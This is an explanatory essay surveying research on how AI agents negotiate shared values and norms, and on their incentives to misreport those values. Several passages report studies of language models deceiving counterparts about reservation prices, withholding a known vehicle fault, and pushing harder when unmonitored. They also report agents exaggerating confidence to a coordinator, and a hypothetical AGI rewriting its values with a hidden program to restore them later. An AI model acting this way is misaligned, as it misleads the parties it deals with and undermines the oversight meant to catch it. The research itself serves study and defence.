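Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, consider a hospital where the administration prioritises patient safety, the legal department privacy, and a government agency national security. A norm in their system has a type (commitment, prohibition or authorisation), a party it applies to, a party on the other side of it, a condition and an action. An authorisation is more than a permission, because if the hospital authorises an officer to read a record and the officer can't get access, the hospital has broken the norm.

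An agent answers an offer by revising it. It can change whom the norm covers, change the condition or the action, or switch the type, for example from an authorisation to a prohibition. In the published example, the hospital administration cares most about privacy, and the exchange with the government agency goes like this:

| Offer from | Proposed norm | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The whole agency may access patient records | Opening offer |
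| Hospital | The agency may not access patient records | Type |
| Agency | The agency may access them in a national security case | Type and condition |
| Hospital | One government officer may access them in such a case | Party covered |

To compare offers, the agent gives each of its values a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the hospital gives privacy 0.7 and national security 0.3. Narrowing access from the whole agency to one officer helps privacy and hurts security, so the hospital scores that step at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An offer's score is the sum of the scores of the steps that lead to it. The agent begins by asking for nearly the best norm it can reach, concedes as the deadline approaches, and accepts once the other side's offer scores at least as well as the offer it would make next.

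This requires much less information than a utility function, but it is crude. A step that helps a value even slightly gets that value's full weight, so a trivial privacy improvement counts as much as a major one. The agent could therefore give up something important for something minor.

### The test with human participants

Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova on 16 computer science students. Each student represented the government agency in a five-minute negotiation with software that represented the hospital. Seven students had to obtain access without conditions. The other nine could settle for access by one officer who presented a security case. Every student also negotiated with a simpler program that conceded one step at a time, regardless of how much time was left.

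In the results below, the joint score is the average of how well the two sides did. The effect size is the difference between the averages being compared, relative to the spread of the data. Researchers usually consider an effect size of 0.8 or more large.

| Measure | Strict goal: Nova / simpler program | Effect size | Flexible goal: Nova / simpler program | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score (0–1) | 0.50 / 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.91 |
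| Rounds | 8.71 / 11 | 0.61 | 8.56 / 9.78 | 0.23 |
| Rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.43 / 3.71 | 0.71 | 7.78 / 4.56 | 1.09 |
| Collaboration (7-point scale) | 4.50 / 3.21 | 0.83 | 4.78 / 3.33 | 0.82 |
| Transparency (7-point scale) | 4.86 / 4.71 | 0.07 | 4.78 / 4.00 | 0.48 |

Only the differences in the flexible group's three ratings were statistically significant. The differences in joint score were large but could be chance (p = 0.08 and 0.09), and they were due in large part to the three students in each group who reached no agreement with the simpler program. According to the printed instructions, every student also negotiated with Nova first. Practice might have helped them in the second negotiation, or a good first deal might have made them less willing to accept a worse one. The study shows that people can negotiate a norm with such an agent and often like the result, but it is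 weak evidence that Nova's strategy produces better agreements.

### Reading a group's values from its rules

The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* treats this kind of bargaining as a way of aggregating values. Each agent predicts how everyone would behave under a proposed norm, estimates how far the outcome would satisfy each of its values, and compares the result with its own priorities. The norm the group adopts is then a compromise between the members' values, reached without averaging them.

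The paper describes the compromise using a hypothetical outsider, the "socially equivalent agent", whose values would make the agreed norms the best possible ones. Those values are the group's "social values". They needn't be the average of the members' values, because they also depend on how the group negotiates and how much power each member has.

The paper leaves open whether such an agent always exists and whether there is only one. In the example of the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, there can be several or none, at least if the outside agent has to use a weighted sum. If the two AIs agree to use each region for the product it suits, outside agents with many different weights would consider that ideal. If they agree to split both regions 60-40, no outside agent with positive weights would consider it ideal, because the split isn't Pareto optimal. So we may learn little from a norm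 about the values behind it, and a bad bargain may not match any sensible set of values.

In this proposal, humans choose the agents' values and define what those values mean in practice, and the agents negotiate only the rules. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe two changes that could remove a conflict between a rule and what a member cares about. The group could change its rules, which they call norm revision, or the member could change its own priorities, which they call value reflection. They find that research has largely neglected value reflection, and propose agents that would start it after repeated conflicts and consult their principals when necessary. Nova does only norm revision, so the hospital still puts privacy first after the deal.

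### Agreeing on the values themselves

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a joint value set. In its method, an agent's value system consists of a set of weights for its values and a table rating how well each option serves each value. Agents can therefore disagree about both how much safety matters and what is safe.

Their example is a group of friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. One friend rates the private car 7 out of 7 for safety and gives safety a weight of 0.2. Another, who doesn't drive well, rates it 3 and gives safety a weight of 0.6. For each friend, the cost of moving to a shared rating x is

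((x − own rating) / (1 − own weight for safety))²

Taking this rating alone, the total cost for these two friends is lowest at 3.8. That is much closer to the second friend's rating, because the formula makes people less flexible about values they care about more. (It also gives an agent a reason to exaggerate how much it cares.)

Each agent sets a limit on how far the shared system may move from its own. Agents with compatible limits form a group that shares one set of weights and ratings, and the rest form other groups. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to data from a public consultation and a European survey of values, and reported substantially better results for individuals than with existing methods.

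Part of that advantage comes from measuring success by how close the shared values are to each person's own, because several groups can stay closer to their members than one consensus can to everybody. Two agents attempting a handshake can't benefit from splitting up this way, because if their limits are incompatible, each ends up in a group of one and there is no handshake.

### Training a language model to negotiate

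Language models can negotiate without ratings or formal rules, but then someone or something has to decide what counts as an agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used other language models to decide. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself.

The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas, from allocating a hospital's last ventilator to dealing with a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. It also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, which are short instructions telling an agent what to prioritise. Some pairs are real conflicts of values, such as seeking everyone's consent versus acting decisively over objections. Others are closer to differences in style, such as writing a formal business memo versus a casual conversation.

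For each dilemma, the two copies received opposite personas and took turns proposing solutions. They had up to seven rounds and could see only the two most recent. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a single practical plan. It had instructions to reject vague principles, agreements to disagree and grudging surrender, but to accept a plan whose details were still under discussion.

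After each negotiation, the first agent wrote up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 on "Collective Agency", a goal from the team's earlier work that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failed negotiation scored zero. The model held eight negotiations on each dilemma, and training made the wording of those that scored above the group's average more likely and the wording of those below it less likely. If seven scored 4 and one failed, the average would be 3.5, so training would strongly discourage the wording that led to the failure.

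The negotiators were less opposed than their personas suggest, because both also had instructions to increase Collective Agency and to take the other's objective into account. They shared an overall goal before they started negotiating, unlike the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI.

### What the training changed

On dilemmas kept out of training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model and those of a model that had learned to pursue Collective Agency alone, by answering questions such as how to plan a family holiday. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the first model's answer, leaving out cases where its preference changed with the order of the answers.

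| Comparison | Resolving the conflict | Collective Agency on conflicts | Collective Agency on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained vs original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Negotiation-trained vs trained alone | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |
| Trained alone vs original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |

These figures come from answers generated with some randomness. When the models always chose the likeliest next word, the negotiation-trained model beat the original at resolving conflicts only 57.1% of the time, with a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points across three runs. Scores on general tests of reasoning and instruction-following changed little.

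Training a model alone on a cooperative-sounding goal made it worse at resolving conflicts, while a model trained to negotiate improved. But the experiment can't establish that negotiating caused the improvement, because the negotiating model also practised on dilemmas, while the one trained alone practised on ordinary planning questions and graded its own answers. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these differences separately.

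An agreement rate of 91% before much training also suggests most of the conflicts were easy to resolve. Even when one agent favored "question the premises" and the other "follow the instructions strictly", they agreed 98.4% of the time. In the hardest pairing, one agent wanted a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanted a plan with some chaos in it, and they still agreed in 82.5% of cases.

In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent has to protect confidentiality, and the other has to pursue justice for the prisoner. The final answer is to encourage the client to confess to the authorities voluntarily. It includes the claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but the client may refuse. The therapist would then have to choose between the two values, and the agents haven't agreed on which should take priority.

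The agents agreed on a plan for one case, and their personas stayed fixed. The training permanently changed the model, but towards a goal the researchers had chosen. Neither negotiator proposed that goal or could reject it.

### Debates between different models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used no personas. They took 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (all since replaced by newer models). The models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was.

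When GPT-4.1 and Gemini answered simultaneously, they agreed immediately in 53.6% of the thousand debates, after discussion in 29.0%, and never in 17.4%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates (0.6%), and Gemini in 41.2%. So in nearly all of the roughly 290 agreements reached by discussion, Gemini accepted GPT-4.1's original verdict rather than reaching a compromise with it.

GPT-4.1 held to its own position much less when the models answered in turn. When Claude answered first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in the first round, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. Two agents negotiating a joint value set might also reach different results depending on which spoke first, even if neither agent's values changed.

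Changing verdicts more often didn't reliably lead to agreement either. When the instructions gave consensus as much importance as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. A small Llama model changed its verdict in 45% of debates and still failed to reach agreement in 28–31%.

The researchers also looked at the reasons the models gave, using another model to label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6–17% in debates where they never agreed.

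This could be because a model that switches to its opponent's verdict has to justify it, and the opponent has just supplied suitable reasons. That is a simpler explanation than the models coming to share values, though both are possible. Each agreement was on a verdict for one case, and the debates didn't test whether the change carried over to another dispute.

Group pressure can also produce agreement. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models lost confidence in their initial moral choice after a group discussion. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max, lost confidence less often when one other participant shared their view than when all the others disagreed. In a two-party handshake, neither agent has such an ally.

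### Agents that write binding rules

In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), language-model agents agreed on norms that applied to everything they did afterwards. Groups of six agents played economic games, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two rules, which became binding if a majority voted for them. The researchers compared these groups with groups that had no rules and groups that received rules from an automated search.

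One game gave each of six agents 10 tokens a round to keep or put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among them. If all six contributed everything, each got 15 tokens back. But an agent got back only 2.5 tokens from its own 10, so each had an incentive to keep its tokens and let the others contribute. Agents could also spend tokens to punish another agent.

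On a stability score with a maximum of about 0.60, groups without rules averaged 0.332, groups that wrote their own averaged 0.380, and groups with the search's rules averaged 0.470. The search had found a rule that made agents pay to punish anyone who contributed too little. None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules across the three games proposed this. They preferred minimum contributions and general appeals to fairness. One rule set a 5% penalty, but no rule required anyone to enforce it at their own expense.

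Negotiated rules did better when circumstances changed. When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, contributing destroyed value. The rules the search had found still required full contributions and scored 0.477, while groups that wrote new rules for the new conditions scored 0.536. A joint value set that can't be revised might fail in the same way.

Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. They may be right, but every agent ran on the same model, so the reluctance could also be specific to that model. The agents had competing interests, since the lowest performer was regularly eliminated, but they didn't have different values. Neither kind of rule made a significant difference in the game most like a value handshake, a trading market in which agents had private valuations and made deals in pairs.

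### Do assigned personas count as values?

AI personas in a negotiation experiment may not express the values they were assigned. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey and tested them in roughly 4,000 conversations. More than half didn't express their assigned values from the outset, and only 2–7% drifted away from them later. If two such personas agreed in a negotiation, an experimenter might think they had reconciled their values when one of them had never expressed its assigned values.

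Agents can also change their positions too little. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) simulated groups in which agents with assigned attitudes to risk rarely changed their core positions, even after acknowledging other arguments. The outcome then depended largely on the group's structure and how it combined opinions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues' negotiators, by contrast, usually agreed within about two rounds. The difference may come from the prompts, which can ask agents either to find a synthesis or to defend their own opinions.

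*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes the broader criticism that experimenters often supply both the structure of the situation and the agent's goal. In real use, a purchasing agent might have instructions to get a good deal while its training inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and no score determines which matters more. An experiment that assigns each side one clear objective leaves out this internal conflict.

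Persona experiments are still relevant to the engineering kind of handshake, because a shopping agent's priorities also come largely from instructions, and its developer needs to know whether it will follow them under pressure. They tell us much less about a merger between agents with stable goals of their own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates are better evidence about that, because the differences between the debaters came from the models themselves. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathetic dialogue. GPT-4.1 also remained the least flexible of the three when the researchers changed the instructions. But a model can show a consistent tendency in moral arguments without having a goal that it would bargain to protect.

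### Can an AI judge recognise an agreement?

In Nova, a party accepts an offer explicitly, and in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, agreement means choosing the same label, so neither needs a judge to decide whether the parties agree. *Learning to Negotiate* uses GPT-4o-mini for this, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues report no test of its decisions against human opinion.

To check the quality scores, GPT-5.2 rescored 100 successful negotiations using the same instructions. It matched the original score in only 28 cases, although 82 were within one point, and the correlation was weak (0.24). GPT-5.2 agreed with itself 91% of the time, so random variation in its scoring doesn't explain the disagreement.

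Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that training depends on how negotiations rank, not on their exact scores. The negotiations that GPT-4o-mini scored 2, 3, 4 and 5 received average scores of 2.00, 3.22, 3.42 and 3.58 from GPT-5.2, so the order was the same. But the lowest group contained only two negotiations, and the averages for the top two groups differ by 0.16. Training compares individual negotiations, and a correlation of 0.24 between the two judges' scores means that they would often rank a pair differently.

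Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini, which judges whether the agents have agreed, sees only the latest exchange. It could miss a condition that one agent set earlier and never withdrew. It might also count one agent politely giving in as a compromise. Since failed talks score zero, training rewards any wording that GPT-4o-mini classifies as agreement. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's answers, which suggests that training improved more than the wording, but GPT-5.2 judged the write-up and not whether both sides had accepted it.

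The published dialogue in the therapist example ends with the justice agent asking for a plan that includes "anonymous reporting mechanisms" and asking whether to finalise it. The other agent then wrote the final answer, which doesn't mention anonymous reporting. A better test would have both agents write down the agreement without seeing each other's version, then apply it to a case they hadn't discussed, such as a client who refuses to confess.

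## Why would an agent tell the truth about its values?

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the agents' values and could compare them with what the agents said. Outside a laboratory, that comparison is harder to make, and an agent can often get a better deal by misrepresenting its values.

Suppose two agents divide 100 units of a resource by Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The first agent's score is the square root of its number of units, and the second's is simply its number of units. If the first agent gets x units, the rule maximises

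√x × (100 − x)

and gives the first agent 33.3 units. If the first agent claims that its score is linear too, the rule maximises x × (100 − x) instead, and the first agent gets 50.

The lie works because the rule takes diminishing returns into account. Going from 33.3 units to 50 raises the first agent's true score by 22% but lowers the second agent's by 25%, so the rule leaves those units with the second agent when both agents report honestly. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same weakness, giving the first agent 38.2 units if it is honest and 50 if it lies.

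The second agent can choose its report as well. The table shows how many units the first agent gets under Nash's rule.

| | Second agent claims linear | Second agent claims square root |
|---|---|---|
| First agent claims linear | 50 | 66.7 |
| First agent claims square root | 33.3 | 50 |

Each agent does better by claiming that its utility is linear, whatever the other agent claims. Kıbrıs (2008) works through the same game in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, using the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff.

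### Crawford and Varian's result

The general result comes from Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Suppose everyone knows that both agents want more of the resource, but only each agent knows how quickly its own returns diminish. Under Nash's rule, each agent's best report is then the least risk-averse utility function available, whatever its true one, so the reports contain no information about the agents' true utility functions. With a single resource, both agents claim linear utility and split the resource equally.

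This lie only moves units from one agent to the other, so it wastes nothing. It favours the more risk-averse agent, which has more room to exaggerate.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, shows that the outcome depends heavily on which reports the rule accepts. Crawford and Varian's agents can't claim to enjoy risk. An arbitrator might enforce that restriction, but two agents bargaining alone have no reason to respect it. Gómez removes the restriction and adds a coin toss to decide who gets everything when the agents' claims are too greedy for Nash's rule to reconcile.

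In an example equivalent to the one above, the first agent can then get anything from 25 to 50 units, and whichever agent commits to its report first can choose the result. The second agent could limit the first to 25 by claiming that 75 units are worth only half as much to it as 100. If both make greedy claims, the coin toss is worth no more to the first agent than a certain 25 units, while the second expects 50. Together that is 75 of the 100 units, so a quarter of the resource is in effect wasted.

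With several resources, an agent can also lie about which ones it prefers, and no single lie is best against every opponent. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that if both agents claim linear scores and each claim is the best reply to the other, the outcome is roughly what they would get if each started with half of every resource and they traded at market prices. For the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, if they get nothing without a deal, that is 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. So two liars can still reach a good deal, provided each knows enough about the other to choose its best lie. But Gómez notes that Sobel also found stable pairs of non-linear lies, which this result doesn't cover.

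### Four ways to misreport

An agent can exaggerate a value by claiming linear utility, which overstates how much it wants the last few units. More crudely, it can multiply every score by ten, which helps it under a weighted sum but not under Nash's rule.

An agent can also invent a value to trade it away. Suppose both agents really are linear, and they must also decide whether their successor will keep its records in the second agent's format. The format is worth 20 units to the second agent, and the first doesn't care. If both are honest, the successor uses the format and the first agent gets 60 units, since Nash's rule shares the extra benefit. If the first agent pretends that the format would cost it 10 units, the successor still uses the format, but the first agent gets 65 units because the rule compensates it for the false cost.

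An agent that omits a conflict usually does so to get a deal at all, rather than to get a larger share of it. For example, a shop's agent that leaves customer profiling off its Alignment Card passes Mnemom's check, and the shopping agent may never find out about the profiling.

Finally, an agent can overstate what it would get without a deal. If the first agent convinces the second that it has another offer of 20 units, Nash's rule gives the first agent 60 units instead of 50. This lie is about the agent's prospects rather than its values, but it affects the same calculation.

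Requiring both agents to commit to their reports before seeing each other's removes only some of the opportunities to lie. A commenter on the forum post *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* pointed out that an agent could still predict its partner's values and tailor a false report to them. When Nash's bargaining rule is used to divide a single resource, the agent doesn't need to predict them, because claiming linear utility is its best report whatever its partner reports.

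### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Reporting rankings instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is true of any rule that picks one winner from a set of rankings without using chance, when three or more options can win. Either one participant always decides the result, or someone can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

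The nine departments voting on French provide an example. Three of them ranked "customer's language" first, "always French" second and "never French" last, but "never French" won when every department voted honestly. Suppose a single agent casts those three votes. If it falsely ranks "always French" first, that option beats each of the others by 5 to 4, and the agent gets its second choice instead of its last.

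The theorem doesn't show that lying usually helps, or that an agent could find a useful lie without knowing how the others will vote. It also allows several procedures that give agents no reason to lie. For example, two agents setting a spending limit could take the median of their two reports and a default they agreed on beforehand. If each wants the limit as close as possible to its own ideal, neither can gain by lying. With reports of 100 and 300 and a default of 200, the limit is 200, and the agent that reported 100 can't lower it by reporting zero instead.

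The agents could also toss a coin and let the winner decide everything. Neither would then have a reason to lie, but they would lose the gains from compromise. In the two-region example, the paperclip AI would expect 70 paperclips and the thumbtack AI 70 thumbtacks, although a deal could give them 100 each.

A second theorem covers agents that can pay each other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a buyer and a seller of one object who each know only their own valuation. The ranges of possible valuations overlap, either party can walk away, and no third party contributes money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

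For example, suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. When each expects the other to bargain shrewdly, the seller asks for two-thirds of its valuation plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its valuation plus $8.33. A seller who values the object at $40 therefore asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33. They don't trade, although a trade would have created $20 of value.

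These two trade only when their valuations differ by at least $25. That captures about 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure does better on average in this example.

A mediator could make honesty optimal here by doing the shading itself. It would ask for both valuations, arrange a trade only if the buyer's was at least $25 above the seller's, and set the price the two would have reached by haggling. Neither party could then gain by lying to the mediator. The theorem therefore allows honest reports, but only if the parties give up some worthwhile deals.

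If an outsider paid the parties to take part, they could be honest and still make every worthwhile deal. In this example, the subsidy would average at least $16.67 per negotiation, which is as much as the trades are worth on average. Binding the parties to take part before they learn their own valuations also works, but some would regret signing.

The theorem assumes that each party's satisfaction rises in direct proportion to its money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find cases in which two parties can trade efficiently. The loss also shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but a handshake has only two parties.

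A fixed price is a simpler solution. If a rule sets the price at $50 and each party can only accept or refuse, neither gains by misreporting, and the trades still capture 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a suitable fixed price captures at least half the gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Two agents could do the same with their values by choosing from a short menu of standard joint value sets. They would miss some good compromises but have fewer ways to misrepresent their values.

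### How language models behave

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Each agent had a reservation price, the limit beyond which it should refuse to trade. They varied which side knew the other's limit and ran 80 negotiations per model in each condition. GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully the agents described their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness.

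When only one side knew both limits, its average honesty rating was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. A rating of 1 means a statement was misleading but technically true. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A second AI judge ranked the experiments in almost the same order but classed more statements as outright lies.

These tactics earned the models nothing. The side that didn't know the other's limit got more than half the gains, because it opened with tougher offers and the better-informed side conceded too much. But training made the tactics more dangerous. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, with no reward for deception, it got better prices and its honesty ratings fell by up to 0.72 points. One trained seller charged more, on average, than the buyer's limit. Trained buyers lost nearly all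 their price advantage when the researchers removed the message channel, which suggests they had learned to profit from what they said.

The buyer and seller in the grocery experiment could also have been honest without losing anything. The seller's limit for rice was always below $2.10 and the buyer's was always above it, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have produced a deal every time.

Other studies examine other kinds of misreporting. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), agents sold a vehicle that they knew had a faulty transmission. All the seller models withheld the fault when it threatened their goal, and a monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations. One negotiation can contain several events, so these aren't percentages. Sellers got higher prices when nobody was monitoring them. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, most often GPT-o4-mini, made up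 alternatives to a deal.

In a survival game described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents did something other than what they had just announced 44% of the time without permission to lie, and 65% of the time with it. Some of these agents may have changed their minds, and an intention isn't a value, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether agents would declare their values truthfully.

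Models don't always deceive when they could. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gave eight models the role of an adviser who knows a number and wants the listener to act on a slightly higher one. Game theory predicts vague advice, but by default the models added their bias to the true number, so an adviser with a bias of 10 would report 50 as 60. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, but an agent meeting a stranger doesn't know how much to subtract. Vague advice would usually have left the advisers worse off, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if vagueness helped them.

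Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did under two procedures of the kind used to match pupils to schools. Incentives don't fully explain the models' honesty, because a procedure under which lying never helps didn't always produce more honesty than one under which it sometimes does.

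### Does disclosure pay?

An honest agent also has to consider what its partner will do with the information. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know the higher figure, but if it reveals that figure, the seller's agent could use it to raise the price.

In experiments where pairs of agents traded two resources, some agents knew only which resource the other preferred, while others knew its exact valuations. Knowing the exact valuations lowered the joint gains of two GPT-6 Sol agents from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, but raised those of two Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72.1% to 85.6%. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, revealing all the valuations rather than only their order cut the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from 94.6% to 64.1%. Several models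 used the extra information to demand a larger share of the gains, though the total was smaller.

Earlier in the year, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably benefit from it. Together, the two studies suggest that the risk of being open depends on the partner's model. Disclosing a ranking, or giving exact scores only to a mediator, seems safer than sending a full utility function to a stranger.

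### Paying for honesty

Payments can make honesty optimal if the money goes to a third party. Suppose the first agent would pay up to 30 units for a successor to follow plan A, and the second would pay up to 20 for it to follow plan B. The successor follows the plan with the higher reported figure, and the winner pays the loser's figure. If both agents report honestly, the first gets plan A and pays 20. Claiming 50 would change nothing for the first agent. The second could win by claiming 35, but it would pay 30 for a plan worth 20 to it.

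This is a simple case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Its drawback is that the pair loses the 20 units. If the payment went to the second agent, that agent could collect more by claiming 29.

VCG also assumes that each agent has one fixed valuation of every outcome. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that language models violate this assumption because their preferences depend on their prompts. It proves that, for any payment scheme, there are prompts under which some agent could sometimes do better by misreporting its values. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be.

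Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty for inaccurate reports in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents reported how confident they were in their own contributions, and a coordinator used only the contributions with the highest reported confidence. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, average reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents exaggerated enough to pass the cutoff. The penalty reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still exaggerated enough to pass.

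The penalty fails near the cutoff because it grows with the square of the exaggeration. Raising a report by 0.05 adds a penalty of only 0.0025 times the penalty's weight, but an agent gets the full benefit of being selected as soon as its report crosses the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues' mechanism cancels that benefit, charges agents for displacing others and rewards accuracy through random audits. When agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each report, only 0.8% crossed the cutoff under this mechanism, compared with 75.3% under the accuracy penalty alone.

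An auditor can check an agent's stated confidence against the facts, because the agent's contribution turns out to be right or wrong. It is harder to check whether an agent's utility function was linear, because no later event shows this as plainly. Penalties also don't help when an agent is sincerely mistaken about itself.

Repeated dealings can help keep an agent honest if its partners have some chance of discovering a lie. Suppose the first agent in the 100-unit example has a 90% chance of another deal after each one, and its partner will never deal with it again after catching it lying. Honesty is then the better policy if the chance of being caught exceeds about 2.5% per deal. This might be enough to keep a shopping agent honest if it visits the same shop every week. A full merger happens only once, so neither AI risks losing future deals with the other, although each may still care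 about its reputation with third parties.

Agents that trust each other may still fail to reach a deal. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports a gap between trust and agreement in repeated negotiations among several language models.

### Changing the values instead of the report

An agent can also avoid lying by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider two agents who must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one rewrites itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. The first agent's report of its values is then true, and a perfect inspection of its code would confirm it.

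They list three conditions that would usually have to hold. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its current values, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. Because of the last condition, better verification would encourage this strategy as well as make lying harder.

In the 100-unit example, the first agent could replace its square-root utility with a linear one. It would then get 50 units honestly, and its original self would approve, since √50 is more than √33.3. But the new agent would later stake those 50 units on a coin flip for 101 or nothing, which its original self would consider a terrible gamble. Lying about its utility would have gained the same 50 units without changing its later decisions.

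An agent would therefore prefer to change back after the deal, perhaps through a hidden program that restores its old values. Its partner would look for such a program, and so would the changed agent, which no longer wants its old values back. Miller and colleagues expect these precautions to make self-modification less attractive.

The ability to self-modify also weakens reputation, because an agent that breaks a promise can then rewrite itself to be trustworthy, so it has less to lose by breaking it. Agents could also rewrite themselves to be incapable of lying, and partners might distrust any agent that refused. But Miller and colleagues describe a case where being unable to lie hurts the agent. An AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if they are unsure. An AI that can't lie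 will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals weakness. If an unharmed castle is worth 100, a raided one 80 and a destroyed one 0, this AI averages 50, while one that could lie gets 80 because attackers can't rely on what it says. An agent with an embarrassing conflict to declare would face the same problem, because honest agents without one would say so and its silence would reveal the conflict.

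If both agents in the $100 example insist on $80, they get nothing. If they had reliable records of the values each held before it knew about the negotiation, they could guard against this by bargaining over those values. But an AI might have changed its values long before then, to prepare for partners it hadn't yet met. Miller and colleagues suggest that where many AIs compete fiercely to survive, each might give up almost all of its original goals for ones that help it influence others. The AIs could agree to limit such changes, though each would have a reason to cheat.

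Today's agents face a simpler version of this problem, because their principals can write the values for them. A company that would accept half the gains from a deal could instruct its purchasing agent to treat anything under 80% as unacceptable. The agent would then declare its values accurately and act on them, but its partner would still be wrong about what the company would accept.

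## Do AI systems act on the values they state?

An honest agent can still be wrong about its own values. Researchers look for these errors by asking a model which of two principles matters more, then giving it cases where the principles conflict and inferring its priorities from its choices.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other subjects. They asked each question in 11 wordings, then followed it with scenarios (124 in all) that made the model pick one of two options. GPT-4.1, for example, agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a scenario where it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve and hit one other person, as its answer implied, but it stayed on course when swerving would hit two people.

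GPT-4.1 also agreed, in 10 of 11 wordings, that pay should depend on contribution. It then had to choose a reason why someone who had contributed 5% less than others wanted an equal bonus. It chose "he wanted more money" when that person was a colleague, but "performance is hard to measure" when the person was "you".

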